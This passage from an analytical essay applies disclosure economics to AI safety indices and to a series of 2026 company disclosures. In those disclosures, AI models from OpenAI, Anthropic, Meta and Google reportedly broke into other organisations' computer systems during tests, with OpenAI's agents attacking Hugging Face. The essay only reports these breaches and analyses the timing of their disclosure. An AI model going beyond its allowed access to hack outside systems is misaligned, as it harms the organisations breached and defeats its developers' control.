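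A company that doesn't answer the index's questions can still earn points for what it has already published, and gets none where it has published nothing. This is a fair way to measure openness, but it doesn't involve the inference in the unraveling argument. A zero for training data means the company said nothing about its data, not that the data are bad. Shen and colleagues, including some of the people behind the index, note that it is unclear what each data indicator is meant to achieve.

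The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, is different because it is meant to grade safety itself. Its reviewers use public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and in the December 2025 edition they gave no company more than a C+. If a company doesn't return the questionnaire, the reviewers have to rely on what is public. A reader who sees only a low grade then can't tell whether the company has poor safety practices or hasn't described good ones.

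Suppose that half of all developers follow some safety practice, that 60% of those publish evidence of it, and that the others have none to publish. The chance that a silent developer follows the practice is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5} \approx 29\%.$$

A reviewer who gives every silent developer a failing grade is wrong about more than a quarter of them. She might still want to do it, because a predictable fail gives developers a reason to publish. But the grade is then partly an incentive, so customers shouldn't use it as an estimate of how safe a developer is.

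IBM's score shows that a company can publish nearly everything on the list and stay in business. Other companies might lose more from the same openness. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may value a documented dataset enough to pay for it, and it may have less to fear from copyright owners. The large frontier developers scored in the middle. The index suggests that they want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little reason to lead. This resembles the earlier case of the sender who only needs to look good enough.

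### The incident disclosures of 2026

In the summer of 2026, four developers disclosed within about two months that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The models had no say in whether or when the companies told the public, so the delays in disclosure are evidence about the companies rather than the models.

The first disclosure was only partly voluntary. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August 2026. Anthropic disclosed three cases on 30 July (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency, July 2026). Meta disclosed one on 5 August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*,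 CNN, August 2026). Google made its disclosure in September, after a press report (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, The Indian Express, September 2026).

The sequence resembles the way other banks followed Citibank in announcing their bad loans. OpenAI's disclosure could have made other developers' silence more suspicious and led Anthropic, then Meta, to disclose too. But other causes would produce a similar sequence.

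One possible explanation is that other developers learned where to look from OpenAI's news. A developer that had never searched its old test logs for this kind of failure had nothing to disclose until it searched them, and a search in late July would turn up cases from the spring. The disclosures would then cluster because the companies found their evidence at the same time, even if none of them felt pressure to disclose.

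A shared contractor would have a similar effect. If the same outside firm had run tests for several developers, a mistake in its setup could have caused several incidents, and after finding one, the firm would check for the rest. The contractor would also know about each case, which makes concealment riskier for every client. This explanation predicts that the developers who disclosed were the contractor's clients and that developers who tested their models elsewhere had nothing to report, whereas peer pressure should affect both groups.

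Exposure by others best explains the first and last disclosures. OpenAI identified its agents after Hugging Face had made the attack public, and Google disclosed its cases after the press had reported them. If Google knew about its cases in August, disclosures by three competitors had not been enough to make it do the same. Peer pressure could explain only Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures, and both companies also had to consider that the affected organisations might go public first.

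A legal duty might also have played a part. If so, companies should have taken a fairly constant time to report incidents after learning of them, whatever their competitors were doing. A duty to notify a regulator or a victim doesn't require a company to tell the public, but it can still lead to publication, because a company that has told the victim no longer controls whether the incident stays secret.

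An observer can't apply the usual unraveling argument to a fifth developer that has said nothing, because here the disclosure is the bad news and a developer with a clean record has nothing to show. Such a developer could announce that it had checked and found no incidents, but observers couldn't verify this unless an outsider had seen the logs.

Suppose that in June the observer thought 30% of developers had had such an incident, that half of those knew about it, and that half of those who knew would disclose it. The chance that a silent developer had had one was then

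$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.75}{0.3 \times 0.75 + 0.7} \approx 24\%.$$

By September she has raised her estimate of the chance that a developer has had an incident from 30% to 60%, because so many turned out to have had one. She also thinks that 90% of the developers that had incidents now know about them, though still only half of those disclose. The chance that a silent developer has had an incident is now 45%. This is below 60%, so silence counts slightly in the developer's favour, but the developer looks worse than it did in June because of what the others revealed about the industry. If she believed that every developer who knew of an incident would disclose it, the chance would fall to 13%.

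Telling these explanations apart requires knowing when each company learned of its own incidents. Anthropic's cases went back to April. If it had known about them since then, it was concealing them until OpenAI's news changed its mind. If it found them in July by going through old tests, it had been silent because, like a sender with no evidence, it had nothing to disclose.
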